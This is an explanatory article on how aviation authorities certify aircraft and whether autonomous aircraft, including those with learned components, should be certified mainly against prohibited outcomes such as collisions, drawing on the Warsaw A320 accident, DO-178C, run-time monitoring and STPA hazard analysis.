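# Negative safety requirements and the certification of autonomous aircraft

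## How aircraft are certified, and what a negative requirement is

A negative safety requirement specifies an outcome that an aircraft must not cause, such as a collision or an exit from permitted airspace, and leaves open how the aircraft avoids it, whereas a positive requirement specifies a function that the aircraft must perform. Aviation authorities use both kinds when they decide whether a design is safe enough to fly. The weight given to each now matters in practice because manufacturers are proposing aircraft that take over a pilot's tasks, sometimes with software trained on data. Some engineers argue that prohibitions suit such aircraft better than any list of a pilot's duties.

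### Type certification

An airline cannot put a new model of airliner into service until an authority has approved its design. This approval, called type certification, covers every aircraft the manufacturer later builds to the same design. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants it in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grants it in the European Union.

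Rushby (2011) describes the certification process in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*. The authority first consults the manufacturer and sets a "certification basis", meaning the applicable regulations plus any special conditions for the case. The manufacturer, whom the rules call the applicant, then proposes a "means of compliance", a plan for satisfying that basis. Most of the remaining work is producing evidence through analyses, tests and reviews, along with the paperwork that ties them together.

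Authorities certify complete aircraft and engines. According to Rushby, software and onboard systems cannot be certified on their own, because regulators have learned from experience that many dangerous situations come from unforeseen interactions between supposedly separate systems. In one incident, the slats (surfaces on the front of the wing that add lift at low speed) retracted during take-off because of false signals that the thrust reversers had unlatched. A review of the slats alone would be very unlikely to reveal this problem. Authorities likewise judge a collision-avoidance program, or a camera used to detect other traffic, as part of a particular aircraft.

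### Intended function and rare failure

The central rule on aircraft systems is section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations. Part 25 covers transport category airplanes (broadly, airliners and large business jets), and section 25.1309 applies to almost everything on board that has a function. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a set of amendments that took effect in September 2024, gave the rule its current wording and brought it closer to EASA's version.

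Under paragraph (a), equipment whose improper functioning would reduce safety must "perform as intended under the airplane operating and environmental conditions". This is a positive requirement, and engineers usually quote it in an older form, that equipment must perform its intended function. For other equipment, such as seat-back screens, the same paragraph contains only a prohibition. The applicant must show that the screens, whether working or broken, do not harm the aircraft, its occupants or the safety-related equipment, but need not show that the screens work.

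Paragraph (b) concerns failure conditions, which are effects on the aircraft, the people aboard or others nearby that one or more failures or errors cause or help to cause. The worse the effect, the rarer it must be. The paragraph describes rarity only in words, such as "remote" and "extremely improbable". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), better known as AC 25.1309-1B, gives the corresponding numbers. It is an advisory circular, which describes one acceptable way to comply and does not have the force of law.

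| Severity class | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | No limit |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significant loss of margin or rise in workload, possibly injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
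| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, a crew too stretched to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

Papers written before the 2024 revision often define a catastrophic failure condition as one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. The FAA now defines catastrophic conditions in terms of deaths, but it still tells applicants to classify a condition that prevents safe flight and landing as catastrophic, unless another circular provides otherwise.

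The probabilities are averages over a whole fleet. Engineers predict how many times the condition will occur in the life of all aircraft of the type, then divide by the total hours those aircraft will fly. For the two rarest grades, the FAA may accept a calculated figure up to three times the limit. Meeting the limits provides some of the evidence a design needs, but the FAA does not necessarily consider it enough. No single failure may produce a catastrophic failure condition, however low its calculated probability. If two failures together would cause such a condition, and one of them could lie hidden for more than a flight, the applicant must also show that extra protection is impractical, that the remaining risk is still remote once the hidden failure is present, and that the hidden failures have a combined probability of no more than one in a thousand.

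Rushby derives the one-in-a-billion figure from the flight hours of a whole fleet. If 100 aircraft of a type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, together they fly about 10⁷ hours. Suppose each aircraft has ten systems with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions apiece, or 100 in all. If none of the 100 is to occur in those 10⁷ hours, each can have a probability of only about 10⁻⁹ per hour. A second calculation, based on accident rates, gives the same figure. The generation of aircraft before heavy use of software had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these accidents. That is a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, which divided among the same 100 conditions gives 10⁻⁹ for each.

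Some aircraft types now number in the thousands and fly far more hours than was originally assumed. If a type flew 10⁸ hours with all 100 conditions exactly at the limit, about ten catastrophes would be expected, even though a condition that meets the limit is supposed to be "not anticipated to occur" in the life of the fleet. The figure is still used as a convention to aid engineering judgement.

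Paragraph (b) is therefore already a list of prohibitions, each with a rate attached. Proposals to certify autonomous aircraft against negative requirements extend a practice that aviation has used for decades. They would change the other half of the rule, which requires someone to state the intended function and show that the aircraft performs it.

### Development assurance and tracing

Failure rates work well for parts such as valves, which wear out, because engineers can count the worn ones. Software does not wear out. When it misbehaves, somebody made a mistake in specifying, designing or writing it, and that mistake was there on the first flight. Testing cannot find every such mistake. The FAA concedes that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible because nobody can determine all the states the system can be in.

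Authorities accept development assurance in its place. This is evidence that the developers specified, built and checked a system with a rigour matched to the harm its errors could do. The usual guide for the aircraft and its systems is *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), published by the standards body SAE International. For software, it refers developers to another industry document, DO-178C. Neither document is law, and official recognition lags behind publication. The FAA's circular *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011) recognises the previous edition, ARP4754A. The FAA had not revised the circular by September 2026, according to *ARP4754B Explained*, a guide from Jama Software, which sells requirements tools. A December 2024 EASA memorandum cites the new edition as an example of a structured approach.

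DO-178C sorts software by the worst failure condition it could contribute to, from Level A (catastrophic) down to Level E (no effect). Software at higher levels must meet more objectives. For the earlier edition, DO-178B (1992), Rushby counts 66 objectives at Level A, 65 at B, 57 at C and 28 at D. People outside the development team must carry out some of these. The developers can choose how to meet the objectives.

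Much of this depends on tracing, the practice of linking each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. For example, the safety analysis for a system that moves fuel between an aircraft's tanks establishes that the aircraft must stay in balance and the engines must have fuel. Engineers turn this into requirements for the fuel system, then into high-level software requirements (which pump runs at which tank levels), then into detailed ones from which a programmer can write code. They can follow the links down to check that they haven't forgotten a requirement, and up to check that every piece of code has a reason to be there. Electronic Design's *DO-178C Enhances Safety-Critical Avionics Software Development* presents the two-way link as an advance on DO-178B, where tracing ran from the top down.

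The upward direction guards against unintended function, which is behaviour that no requirement called for. Rushby groups it with malfunction and loss of function as ways a function can fail, and considers loss often the least serious of the three. A pilot whose autopilot switches off can fly by hand, but an autopilot that pushes the nose down unasked creates a new problem. Testers look for unintended function by writing tests from the requirements alone and then measuring which parts of the code the tests run. Code that never runs points to a missing test, a missing requirement or something that should not be in the program. According to Jama Software, ARP4754B changes the term to "unintended behavior" and puts more emphasis on tests with out-of-range inputs, noise on the data lines and interrupted power.

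Tracing can establish that the code matches the requirements, but not that the requirements are correct. Rushby concluded that essentially all failures of flight software came from improper requirements and none from programming errors. He relied on incident reports and anecdote because companies do not publish their internal data.

There is also a gap in the logic. The severity scale is in failures per hour, while the DO-178 objectives are about correctness, and it is not obvious how more evidence of correctness buys a lower failure rate. Rushby sketches an answer that builds on work by Bertolini, Strigini and Littlewood. Call software perfect if it will never suffer a safety failure, however long it runs. Then

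P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, given that it is imperfect).

Aircraft certification in effect sets the last term to 1 and relies on development assurance to make the first one tiny. However, several incidents involved software with far fewer than 10⁹ hours of service, so Rushby puts the real failure rate of recent software at perhaps 10⁻⁷ per hour, or worse. If the heavy testing of complete aircraft accounts for a factor of 10⁻³, Level A assurance delivers only about a one in 10,000 chance of imperfection. These numbers are rough, and Rushby says the sketch takes shortcuts. Still, they suggest that meeting the one-in-a-billion target depends on more than the software process, including the caution and long experience of the companies that apply it.

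### Why a learned component breaks the tracing

A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from training on data, not from written rules. Suppose a drone must detect other aircraft with a camera and a neural network. Engineers can write requirements for the whole system, such as a detection range and a permitted rate of misses. They cannot write the more detailed requirements at the next level down, because nobody can state in rules which patterns of pixels are an aircraft. For the same reason, they train a network on labelled images instead of programming the detector by hand.

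The network's behaviour depends on numerical weights, often millions of them, which training adjusts together. Reviewers cannot trace any single weight to a requirement or remove one as surplus. The coverage measurement is also misleading, because the program that runs a network can be little more than a loop of multiplications and additions, and a handful of images may execute all of it. Testers can therefore execute every line of code and leave nearly all of the network's behaviour unexamined. Some of that behaviour may be unintended function, such as a response to lens flare that no requirement mentions, and no unexecuted code would reveal it. The FAA and EASA have both published roadmaps for artificial intelligence in aviation, but DO-178C by itself does not accommodate such a component well.

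### Accidents, hazards and prohibitions

An accident is an event that causes death, injury or other unacceptable loss, such as a delivery drone hitting a helicopter. A hazard is a state of the aircraft that can lead to an accident in some foreseeable conditions, for example when the drone is 100 metres from the helicopter and closing. Whether the hazard ends in an accident may depend on things outside the drone's control, such as which way the helicopter turns.

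Hazards and failure conditions overlap without being the same. A failure condition has a failure or an error somewhere among its causes. The drone can get into the helicopter's path with every part in working order and nobody having made an identifiable mistake. (The severity class "hazardous" is a separate matter again, a grade of failure condition.)

A positive requirement specifies a function the system must perform, such as "On command, the drone shall lower its package to the ground". A negative requirement, or prohibition, specifies an outcome that must not occur, or must not occur more often than a stated rate. An example, with invented figures, is "the drone shall not come within 150 metres of another aircraft more than once in ten million flight hours".

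The word "not" is a poor guide to whether a requirement is negative. "The drone shall maintain a separation of at least 150 metres" and "the drone shall not come closer than 150 metres" are the same prohibition and belong in the same category. If d(t) is the distance in metres to the nearest aircraft at time t, the first means that d(t) ≥ 150 at every moment of the flight, and the second means that d(t) is never below 150, so any flight that violates one violates the other. Conversely, "the drone shall not fail to lower its package" is worded as a prohibition but requires the drone to perform a function.

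A rough test for a negative requirement is whether an aircraft that never leaves the ground would comply. A parked drone meets a requirement to keep well clear of other air traffic, but not one to deliver packages. The test is rough because an airborne aircraft can meet few requirements by doing nothing. It is better to ask whether the requirement specifies how the aircraft must achieve the result. "The drone shall maintain separation by climbing" rules out flights in which the drone safely turns away instead, so it prescribes a function in addition to the prohibition.

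In practice a designer needs both kinds of requirement. In Rushby's example, the outcome to avoid is a fire in the cargo hold. One way to avoid it is a system that detects and suppresses fires. That system must perform a function, can itself fail, and may introduce new hazards.

### What "autonomous" means

Aviation has no standard vocabulary for automation. In its *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025), the FAA proposes four categories. It applies them to tasks rather than whole aircraft because it considers a broad term like "autonomous aircraft" unhelpful for setting requirements. One task, keeping clear of other traffic, can illustrate all four categories.

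- **Assistive:** the automation helps the pilot perform the task. A display shows nearby traffic, and the pilot steers.
- **Supervised:** the automation performs the task while the pilot monitors it, ready to correct it or take over.
- **Alternative:** the automation performs the task unsupervised, though perhaps not in all conditions. Where it cannot cope, in bad weather for instance, the pilot does the job.
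- **Autonomous:** the automation performs the task unsupervised, and the pilot has no means of performing it.

A single aircraft can mix these categories. It might hold its altitude under supervision and avoid traffic autonomously. "Autonomous aircraft" is best read as an aircraft with at least one task that matters to safety in the last category, although many engineers use the phrase more loosely.

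The last category removes the crew's ability to intervene, which present safety analyses rely on. The FAA's circular lets applicants assume that the crew will deal with a failure correctly, provided that they can recognise it and the necessary action does not overload them. Pilots also handle situations that neither the designer nor the operator anticipated. For an autonomous task, nobody can step in, so the FAA expects the automation to identify and carry out appropriate behaviour in all possible operating conditions. This positive requirement has no clear limit, because somebody would have to work out what "appropriate" means in every condition the aircraft could meet, including those nobody has thought of yet.

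## The case for certifying against hazards, and the case against

The argument for certifying autonomous aircraft mainly against prohibitions has five premises, which come from several authors working on different problems.

1. Many accidents involving software happen when the software does what its developers specified, so meeting a specification does not show that an aircraft is safe.
2. Nobody can list everything a competent pilot does, and the obvious things a pilot would never do go unwritten.
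3. A learned component has no written design intent to which reviewers could trace its behaviour.
4. The outcomes an aircraft must not cause are few enough to list.
5. A prohibition leaves designers free to choose how to comply.

People draw two conclusions from these premises. The weak claim is that certification must add prohibitions to its functional requirements. The strong claim is that prohibitions can replace functional requirements, at least for the tasks a pilot used to perform. Most of the evidence supports the weak claim, but much of it does not support the strong one.

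### The Warsaw accident

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people aboard ran off the end of a runway at Warsaw and hit an embankment, killing one pilot and one passenger. The official *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation, 1994) found that the aircraft was serviceable, although three of its tyres were badly worn.

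An airliner slows down on the runway using spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes. Spoilers are panels on top of the wings that rise to destroy lift and press the wheels onto the ground. Thrust reversers turn some of the engines' thrust forwards. Because spoilers and reversers can be dangerous in the air, the A320's software kept them locked until it had evidence of a landing. The reversers unlocked only when the shock absorbers on both main landing gear legs were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each leg. The spoilers could deploy under the same condition, or if the wheels on both legs were turning faster than the equivalent of 72 knots. The brakes had a separate condition, also based on wheel speed.

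Air traffic control had warned the crew of wind shear, a sudden change of wind, so they flew the approach about 20 knots faster than normal. The wind then shifted behind them, and at touchdown the tailwind was about 18 knots, above the limit of 10. The pilot banked to the right to counter a crosswind, and the right wheels touched first, 770 metres along a flooded 2,800-metre runway. The wings were still producing so much lift that the left landing gear leg did not compress for another nine seconds. During that time the crew tried the brakes and selected full reverse thrust, but neither worked. When the left leg compressed, 1,275 metres of runway remained. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots.

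The textbook *Software Engineering*, in the extract O'Reilly published as *Safety requirements*, treats this as a case of a correct program with an incomplete specification: "The software worked, but the system failed." The commission instead named the crew's decisions as the cause, and said that the aircraft's design and gaps in its operating manual had also affected what the crew did.

Leyman's later model of the landing, in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (1996), shows how much the software mattered. He estimated that the aircraft would have needed about 3,160 metres to stop. If the braking sequence had started on time and nothing else had changed, his table gives 2,745 metres, just inside the runway. (The 2,510 metres in his discussion also assumes that the tyres did not aquaplane, or slide on a film of water.) But if the crew had kept to the airline's own limits for airspeed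 and tailwind, and landed with the wings level, both legs would have compressed and the aircraft would have stopped at about 2,225 metres. Leyman thought it unprofitable to single out one cause, but he criticised the software's conditions, which worked up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. The airline allowed pilots to add 20 knots, which left only 3 for gusts.

The first premise requires only that software contributed to an accident without malfunctioning, as it did at Warsaw. The accident supports the rest of the argument less well, because the software was enforcing a prohibition. *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2024) explains that it was there to prevent the use of reversers in the air. In 1991, a reverser deployed on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 during its climb and caused a crash that killed all 223 people aboard. The A320's designers were right to prohibit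 the use of reversers in the air, but they chose a poor test of whether the aircraft was airborne.

Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, identifies the hazard at Warsaw as inadequate deceleration after landing. Certifying against hazards would have helped only if someone had also listed this one and checked the lock against it. The crew knew they were on the ground but could not override the lock. The commission asked Airbus to study an emergency override, which would need a pilot to operate it.

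### Flawed requirements

Looking beyond the Warsaw accident, Leveson and Thomas (2023) write in *Communications of the ACM* that many, and perhaps most, software-related accidents occurred when the software operated exactly as specified, which puts the fault in the requirements. In an earlier column for the same magazine, Leveson wrote that she had seen hundreds of software-related accidents over 40 years, and that in none had programmers wrongly implemented requirements that were correct, complete and safe.

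Rushby reached the same conclusion about flight software, and he too relied on reports and experience rather than a systematic count. This evidence is also skewed by selection, because accident investigators see software that has already been through development assurance, which exists to remove programming errors. If few such errors appear in accident reports, the process may be working. The accident record therefore gives good reason to worry about requirements, but it doesn't justify ending the checks of code against them.

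Leveson and Thomas do not conclude that authorities should write a list of prohibitions and test the finished aircraft against it. Several of their criticisms count against that simple version of the proposal:

- They reject assurance after the fact. By the time a design is complete, its early decisions are hard to change, and engineers have an incentive to look for small patches that they can argue are safe enough.
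- They doubt that anyone can calculate the probability of software behaving unsafely. A prohibition with a permitted rate, such as one collision in a billion hours, requires some such figure.
- They doubt formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that software meets its requirements. A proof of this kind is no help if the requirements are wrong, and no complete formal model exists of an aircraft together with the people who operate it.

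On the last point they cite Tony Hoare, a pioneer of formal methods, who conceded in 1996 that failures had nearly always come from poor requirements analysis or poor management. A prohibition is also a requirement, so if it specifies the wrong distance or omits a situation, a correct proof will show only that the aircraft meets a faulty rule.

Their case against formal notation is less convincing than their case against relying on proofs. They argue that it makes requirements harder for other specialists to review. Yet Ladkin's *Analysis of a Technical Description of the Airbus A320 Braking System* (1995) used a formal notation to express and complete the crew manual's account of the A320's brakes. Writing a description precisely can expose what it leaves out, but the work still needs someone who knows about crosswind landings on flooded runways.

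Leveson and Thomas want engineers to identify the safety constraints on the whole system's behaviour before designing it, then allocate them to its parts. Many of these constraints would be prohibitions. Leveson and Thomas consider it an open question how to assure that an AI component satisfies its constraints. They think full autonomy is reasonable for many fairly simple systems, but expect disaster if engineers remove human ingenuity from complex ones.

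### What pilots know without being told

Aviation rules leave a good deal to the pilot. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, observe that system requirements assume a trained operator will behave professionally but never spell out what this involves. When software replaces the operator, its expected behaviour is just as poorly specified.

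Some of the examples Fisher and colleagues give are obvious. A pilot knows that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts, may recognise a sound as bad without having heard it before, and would notice if a wing came off. No rule requires the operator to keep checking that the aircraft has two wings, and not every fault of this kind has a sensor. An autonomous system would have to be explicitly designed to detect the loss, and would then have to avoid any manoeuvre that needed both wings. Fisher and colleagues also cite a real case in which an engine exploded and set off many seemingly unrelated alerts. The pilot worked out what had happened and landed safely.

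They recommend that regulators write "negative regulations", which state what would be bad. For example, an automated air traffic control system should never instruct two aircraft to collide, and a robot that assists people should never harm one. Existing regulations assume compliance with such rules. With negative regulations, certification would have to show both that the system does what people want and that it does not do what they don't want.

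Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) support the premise from a different starting point in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, written for a working group of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) with members from industry, academia and government. They note that people are expected to take a "reasonable" course of action, but that what is obviously reasonable to a person is very difficult to express as requirements.

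Fisher and colleagues also say that the things a system must never do "can be hard to list". If so, a list of prohibitions will be incomplete for the same reason as a list of duties. Someone who forgets to write "fasten seat belts before take-off" can also forget to write "do not take off while passengers are standing".

Prohibiting outcomes rather than actions avoids this problem. A list of forbidden actions would be as open-ended as a list of duties, since there are endless ways to fly into a helicopter. A list of forbidden outcomes would be shorter, because all those ways end in the same collision. The argument from unwritten competence therefore supports prohibitions on what happens to the aircraft and the people around it, but not a rulebook of things the software must not do.

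The premise also doesn't show that positive requirements are hopeless. Fisher and colleagues propose deriving many of them from the way authorities license people. If a licence tests a physical skill, such as the fine adjustments needed for a landing, engineers can test the software in simulation. If it tests knowledge with a written exam, they should use scenarios instead, because software could memorise the answers without being able to apply them. Then they should consider what the examiners never tested because every adult has it, such as common sense or a wish to stay alive. This procedure won't recover everything a pilot knows, but it recovers some of it in a form engineers can check.

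### Surprises in a learned component

DO-178C calls for confidence that software has no unintended function. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) summarises this as showing that there are no surprises. Cofer, who works at the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, thinks neither tracing nor code coverage can show this for a learned component, and in 2020 he did not think formal methods could do so yet.

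The surprises come from inputs unlike those in the training data. Cofer's *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* describes how such an input can produce a pattern of activity in a neural network that never occurred in training, leading to an unexpected and possibly dangerous output. To simulate this, his team took a network that steered a taxiing aircraft by camera, trained it only on images taken in the morning, and ran it at four in the afternoon. The fault was in the choice of training images, not in any line of code that a reviewer could find and delete.

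Cofer accepts that the component may behave unexpectedly and proposes to stop that behavior from affecting the aircraft's safety. This calls for run-time assurance, in which a trusted monitor overrides the component when it is about to break a prohibition. It also changes the meaning of "no unintended function" to allow the network to do things nobody intended, as long as they don't make the aircraft unsafe.

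*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) partly attributes the difficulty to randomness, and treats learned systems as unable to repeat their outputs. But a network with fixed weights will normally give the same answer to the same image. Testers can repeat the result, but they still have no written reason for it.

The premise is sound, but it does not favour negative requirements over positive ones. Reviewers cannot trace either "detect other aircraft at two kilometres" or "do not collide" into a network's weights. The lack of written intent favours requirements that engineers can check from outside the component, by watching its outputs or the aircraft's path, and these can include positive requirements such as a detection range.

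One advantage of prohibitions is that the designer can ask how a component might contribute to each forbidden outcome without knowing how it works inside. Smith, Denney and Pai propose a classification of these contributions in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*. For a traffic detector, they might include missing an aircraft or reporting one too late. Each has to be dealt with somewhere, and protection outside the component is unlikely to deal with all of them. A review of the research, cited in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), concluded that no single method suffices at every level of criticality. In-flight monitoring, formal proof and architectural restrictions each met only some of the certification objectives.

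### A short list and a free choice of means

The list of forbidden outcomes for the whole aircraft looks short. It would include hitting another aircraft, hitting the ground out of control, leaving the permitted airspace and running off a runway. Hazard analysis exists to address the separate problem of whether anyone can know that such a list is complete.

Even a short list of prohibitions can contain conflicts. Fisher and colleagues imagine an unmanned aircraft that is certain to crash. It can stay inside its permitted boundary and come down on a populated area, or cross the boundary and come down where nobody lives. A remote pilot should tell air traffic control and cross the boundary. Software given two equally ranked prohibitions has no basis for choosing between them, so the list needs an order of priority, and setting that order takes some of the judgement the list was supposed to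 make unnecessary.

The best evidence that prohibitions give designers freedom comes from conventional airliners. Earlier versions of the US rule on thrust reversers required an aircraft to be able to recover if one deployed in flight. This became harder as airliners with two large engines, which had less control to spare, replaced older designs. The FAA's *Unwanted In-Flight Thrust Reversal of Turbojet Thrust Reversers* (2024) explains that under the present rule, a manufacturer can still show that the aircraft remains controllable, but it can instead show that unwanted reversal is not anticipated to occur, or combine the two approaches. The circular gives design flexibility and safety as aims of the change. It also says that the old methods did not always produce robust designs.

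The same document shows that a designer who is free to choose how to obey one rule still has to check that choice against all the others. Among the features that may reduce the risk, the FAA lists a lock that prevents reversal in flight even if the crew commands it. It also lists ensuring that an undamaged reverser responds to any command the crew can be expected to give, as section 25.1309(a) requires. The FAA cites two accidents, in 1978 and 2002, in which a failure to respond to pilots' commands was a contributing factor. The A320 at Warsaw had such a lock, and it delayed the reversers' response.

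### The objection from requirements engineering

Requirements writers often learn to avoid the word "not". TechWell's *Debate*, a post for business analysts, recommends stating the required behaviour in positive language wherever possible. Its example is a steep path in Portsmouth, England, painted with the rule "No cycling, no skateboarding". Read literally, the rule permits scooters and rollerblades, so the author would prefer "Pedestrians only".

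The main strength of the positive version is that it covers cases nobody foresaw. A "Pedestrians only" rule excludes even a vehicle that nobody thought of, which a list of banned vehicles would allow. An aircraft certified against prohibitions has the same weakness as the list, since it is permitted to do anything its certifiers forgot to forbid.

But the sign bans a way of travelling, when its purpose is to prevent collisions. A rule against descending faster than walking pace would cover cyclists, sledges and tanks without naming any of them. The proposed remedy is also unavailable for many of a pilot's tasks. "Pedestrians only" works because everyone knows what a pedestrian is. The equivalent for an autonomous aircraft would be a complete list of acceptable behaviour, and people considered prohibitions because no such list exists.

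A more serious form of the objection is that negative requirements are harder to verify, because a tester can watch an aircraft perform a function but cannot show from a single flight that something never happens. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that must have fewer than one accident per million hours. Confirming this with real-world data would mean operating unverified vehicles for a long time. If accidents occur at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one per million hours, a fleet must therefore run for about three million hours without an accident. For a rate of one per billion, it must run for about three billion hours, which is 300 times the lifetime flying of the 100-aircraft fleet in Rushby's calculation.

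Leahy and colleagues therefore want engineers to refine such a requirement into functional ones before verifying it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a drone must not come within 150 metres of another aircraft. Other traffic closes at up to 100 metres per second, and the drone needs 12 seconds to recognise an aircraft, choose a manoeuvre and stop the distance from shrinking. The distance can shrink by 1,200 metres in that time, so the drone must detect the aircraft at 1,350 metres or more, which testers can check under ordinary conditions.

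The restated requirement is easier to verify, but it is not equivalent to the original. An aircraft closing at 150 metres per second covers 1,800 metres in those 12 seconds, so a drone that detects it at 1,350 metres can meet its specification and still be hit. This illustrates the first premise, that a system can perform every function on its list and still have an accident, because the people who derived the functions made an assumption that turned out to be wrong. Leahy and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and call for research on how to verify that a refinement is correct and complete. Until such methods exist, there is a good case for keeping the original prohibition in the specification alongside the functions derived from it.

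Jahanian (2025), in *What was Said, What was not Said*, defends negative requirements from experience in the process industry, where automatic systems shut down plant before it becomes dangerous. Specifications there are usually positive, such as a requirement that a valve close if the pressure in a tank exceeds 98 bar. Negative ones, such as a requirement that no reset command energise a trip relay while a pump is in emergency shutdown, are much rarer. Jahanian suggests this is partly because project engineers expect suppliers to know about such faults already. But some faults are specific to a project, and no supplier could know about them.

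Leaving out negative requirements raises the risk of systematic faults, which are faults that people build into a system by mistake. Verification checks a system against its specification, so if the specification doesn't mention an unwanted behaviour, nobody is obliged to look for it. The fault can then lie dormant until commissioning or operation. Jahanian adds that a useful negative requirement rules out an event that the rest of the specification never mentions, rather than just restating a positive requirement in negative form.

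This answers the complaint that prohibitions are redundant, but not the complaint that they are open-ended. Jahanian concedes that including prohibitions is sometimes impractical or undesirable. As an alternative, he proposes an exploratory inspection of the control program, either by tracing how faulty inputs could produce wrong outputs or by running many automatically generated tests. Tracing works because people wrote the program as logic that an analyst can follow. This is not true of a neural network's weights, so generated tests carry over better to neural networks. His evidence is professional experience, and he gives no figures for how many faults either method found.

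### How much is new

Section 25.1309(b) already consists of prohibitions with rates attached, and manufacturers write similar limits for individual systems. Leveson quotes one in *Applying Systems Thinking to Safety Requirements*: inadvertent braking of all the wheels during take-off, after the aircraft passes the speed beyond which the crew must continue, shall occur less than five times in a billion flights. She gives it as an example of the traditional approach, which she thinks confuses safety with reliability, so writing a requirement as a prohibition does not by itself avoid her objection.

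Paragraph (b) covers only failure conditions, whereas the proposed prohibition on a hazard would also apply when nothing had failed. This gap matters more for an autonomous aircraft, because there is no pilot to deal with such situations. Extending the limits to cover them would be a substantial change, but it would fit the weak claim and leave the rest of the rule intact.

Changing paragraph (a), which requires equipment to perform as intended, would be more radical, and here the sources give the strong claim little support. Fisher and colleagues want both kinds of requirement, as does Jahanian. Leveson writes in an earlier column that most safety-critical systems have a mission as well as constraints on how they may achieve it. Her example is a chemical plant that reliably makes its product while polluting its surroundings. The constraint against pollution is essential, but it doesn't specify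 what the plant is for. A further objection is that an aircraft that never leaves the ground satisfies every prohibition.

The strong claim is more plausible if it is limited to a single learned component. Prohibitions would replace that component's detailed functional requirements, while the rest of the aircraft kept its own. Cofer describes an effort of this kind at the standards body ASTM, whose standard F3269 covers ways of bounding the behaviour of unmanned aircraft that contain complex functions. The goal was monitoring good enough for the FAA to let a manufacturer keep changing the complex function after certification without recertifying the whole vehicle. If that worked, the FAA would care much less about what was inside the component.

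Even if an aircraft is certified against hazards, its monitor must recognise danger in time, and the function that takes over must be able to fly the aircraft. Both therefore need positive requirements and evidence that they meet them. Cofer's taxiing aircraft had to stay on the runway or taxiway, but it also had to avoid stopping on the runway without good reason. A taxiing aircraft can at least stop, whereas one in flight must keep producing lift, steering and looking for somewhere to land, and somebody has to specify how well it does each of them.

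## Finding the outcomes to be prohibited

An authority can hold an aircraft only to the prohibitions that somebody has thought of. Engineers look for them through hazard analysis, a systematic search for hazards and their causes. With aviation's established method, engineers start from an aircraft's functions and consider how each could go wrong. With a newer method, they start from the accidents to be prevented and identify the commands that could cause them.

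### Starting from functions

The established method is functional hazard assessment. The FAA's *Draft AC 25.1309-1B* (2022), an earlier version of its current circular on system safety, includes it as a way to identify failure conditions. Engineers list the functions of the aircraft or system and ask what would happen if each one stopped, stopped without anyone noticing, worked incorrectly, or started unintentionally. They repeat this for each phase of flight, because a fault that is harmless at the gate may be deadly during take-off. Then they grade each effect by severity, up to catastrophic, and the grade determines how rare the effect must be.

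The function of slowing an airliner on the ground can fail in several ways. If all the wheel brakes stop working on landing, the aircraft may run off the runway. If only the left brakes work, it may swerve. If the brakes come on late in the take-off run, when the crew can no longer stop safely, the aircraft may not reach flying speed. Examining such failures leads to prohibitions like the limit on inadvertent braking that Leveson quotes.

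The method needs a complete list of functions, and nobody has listed all the functions a pilot performs. If engineers assessing an autonomous aircraft forget a function, they will not identify or grade its failure conditions.

Functional hazard assessment also directs attention to failures. An assessment of the A320 could well have included thrust reversers that do not deploy after landing. Engineers would then have looked for the valves, switches and wires whose failure could cause this, but none of these failed in the Warsaw accident. The FAA's definition of a failure condition includes errors, so a badly chosen condition in the software counts. However, asking how a function can be lost gives little help in finding the particular crosswind landing in which software that works as specified will keep the reversers from deploying.

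### Starting from accidents

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from Leveson's group at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control. Accidents happen, on this view, when a person or a computer gives a command that is unsafe in the circumstances, whether or not anything has broken. Scarinci, Quilici and colleagues (2019), in *Requirement Generation for Highly Integrated Aircraft Systems Through STPA*, a joint project of MIT and the Brazilian manufacturer Embraer, applied it to an airliner's air management system. This system draws air from the engines to pressurise and heat the cabin and to keep ice off the wings. The analysis has six steps:

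1. Name the accidents, which STPA's users also call losses. For the air system they were death or injury, damage to the aircraft, and an interrupted or delayed mission.
2. Name the hazards. One was air pressure that is too high or too low.
3. Turn each hazard into a constraint. The system must not let the pressure go outside the limits for the place the air is going.
4. Draw a control diagram. It shows each controller, human or automatic, with the commands it sends and the feedback it receives.
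5. Look for unsafe control actions. For every command, ask whether it would be dangerous to give it, not to give it, to give it too early or too late, or to continue it for too long or too short a time.
6. Work out why a controller might act in that way, and write requirements to prevent it.

The sixth step often depends mainly on what the controller believes. Scarinci and colleagues cite the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when airspeed readings were faulty and other cockpit cues were inconsistent. By their account, the crew thought the aircraft was flying too fast when it was in a low-speed stall, and tried to slow it down. Asking why a pilot would think it right to slow down in a stall leads an analyst to examine the instruments and the training.

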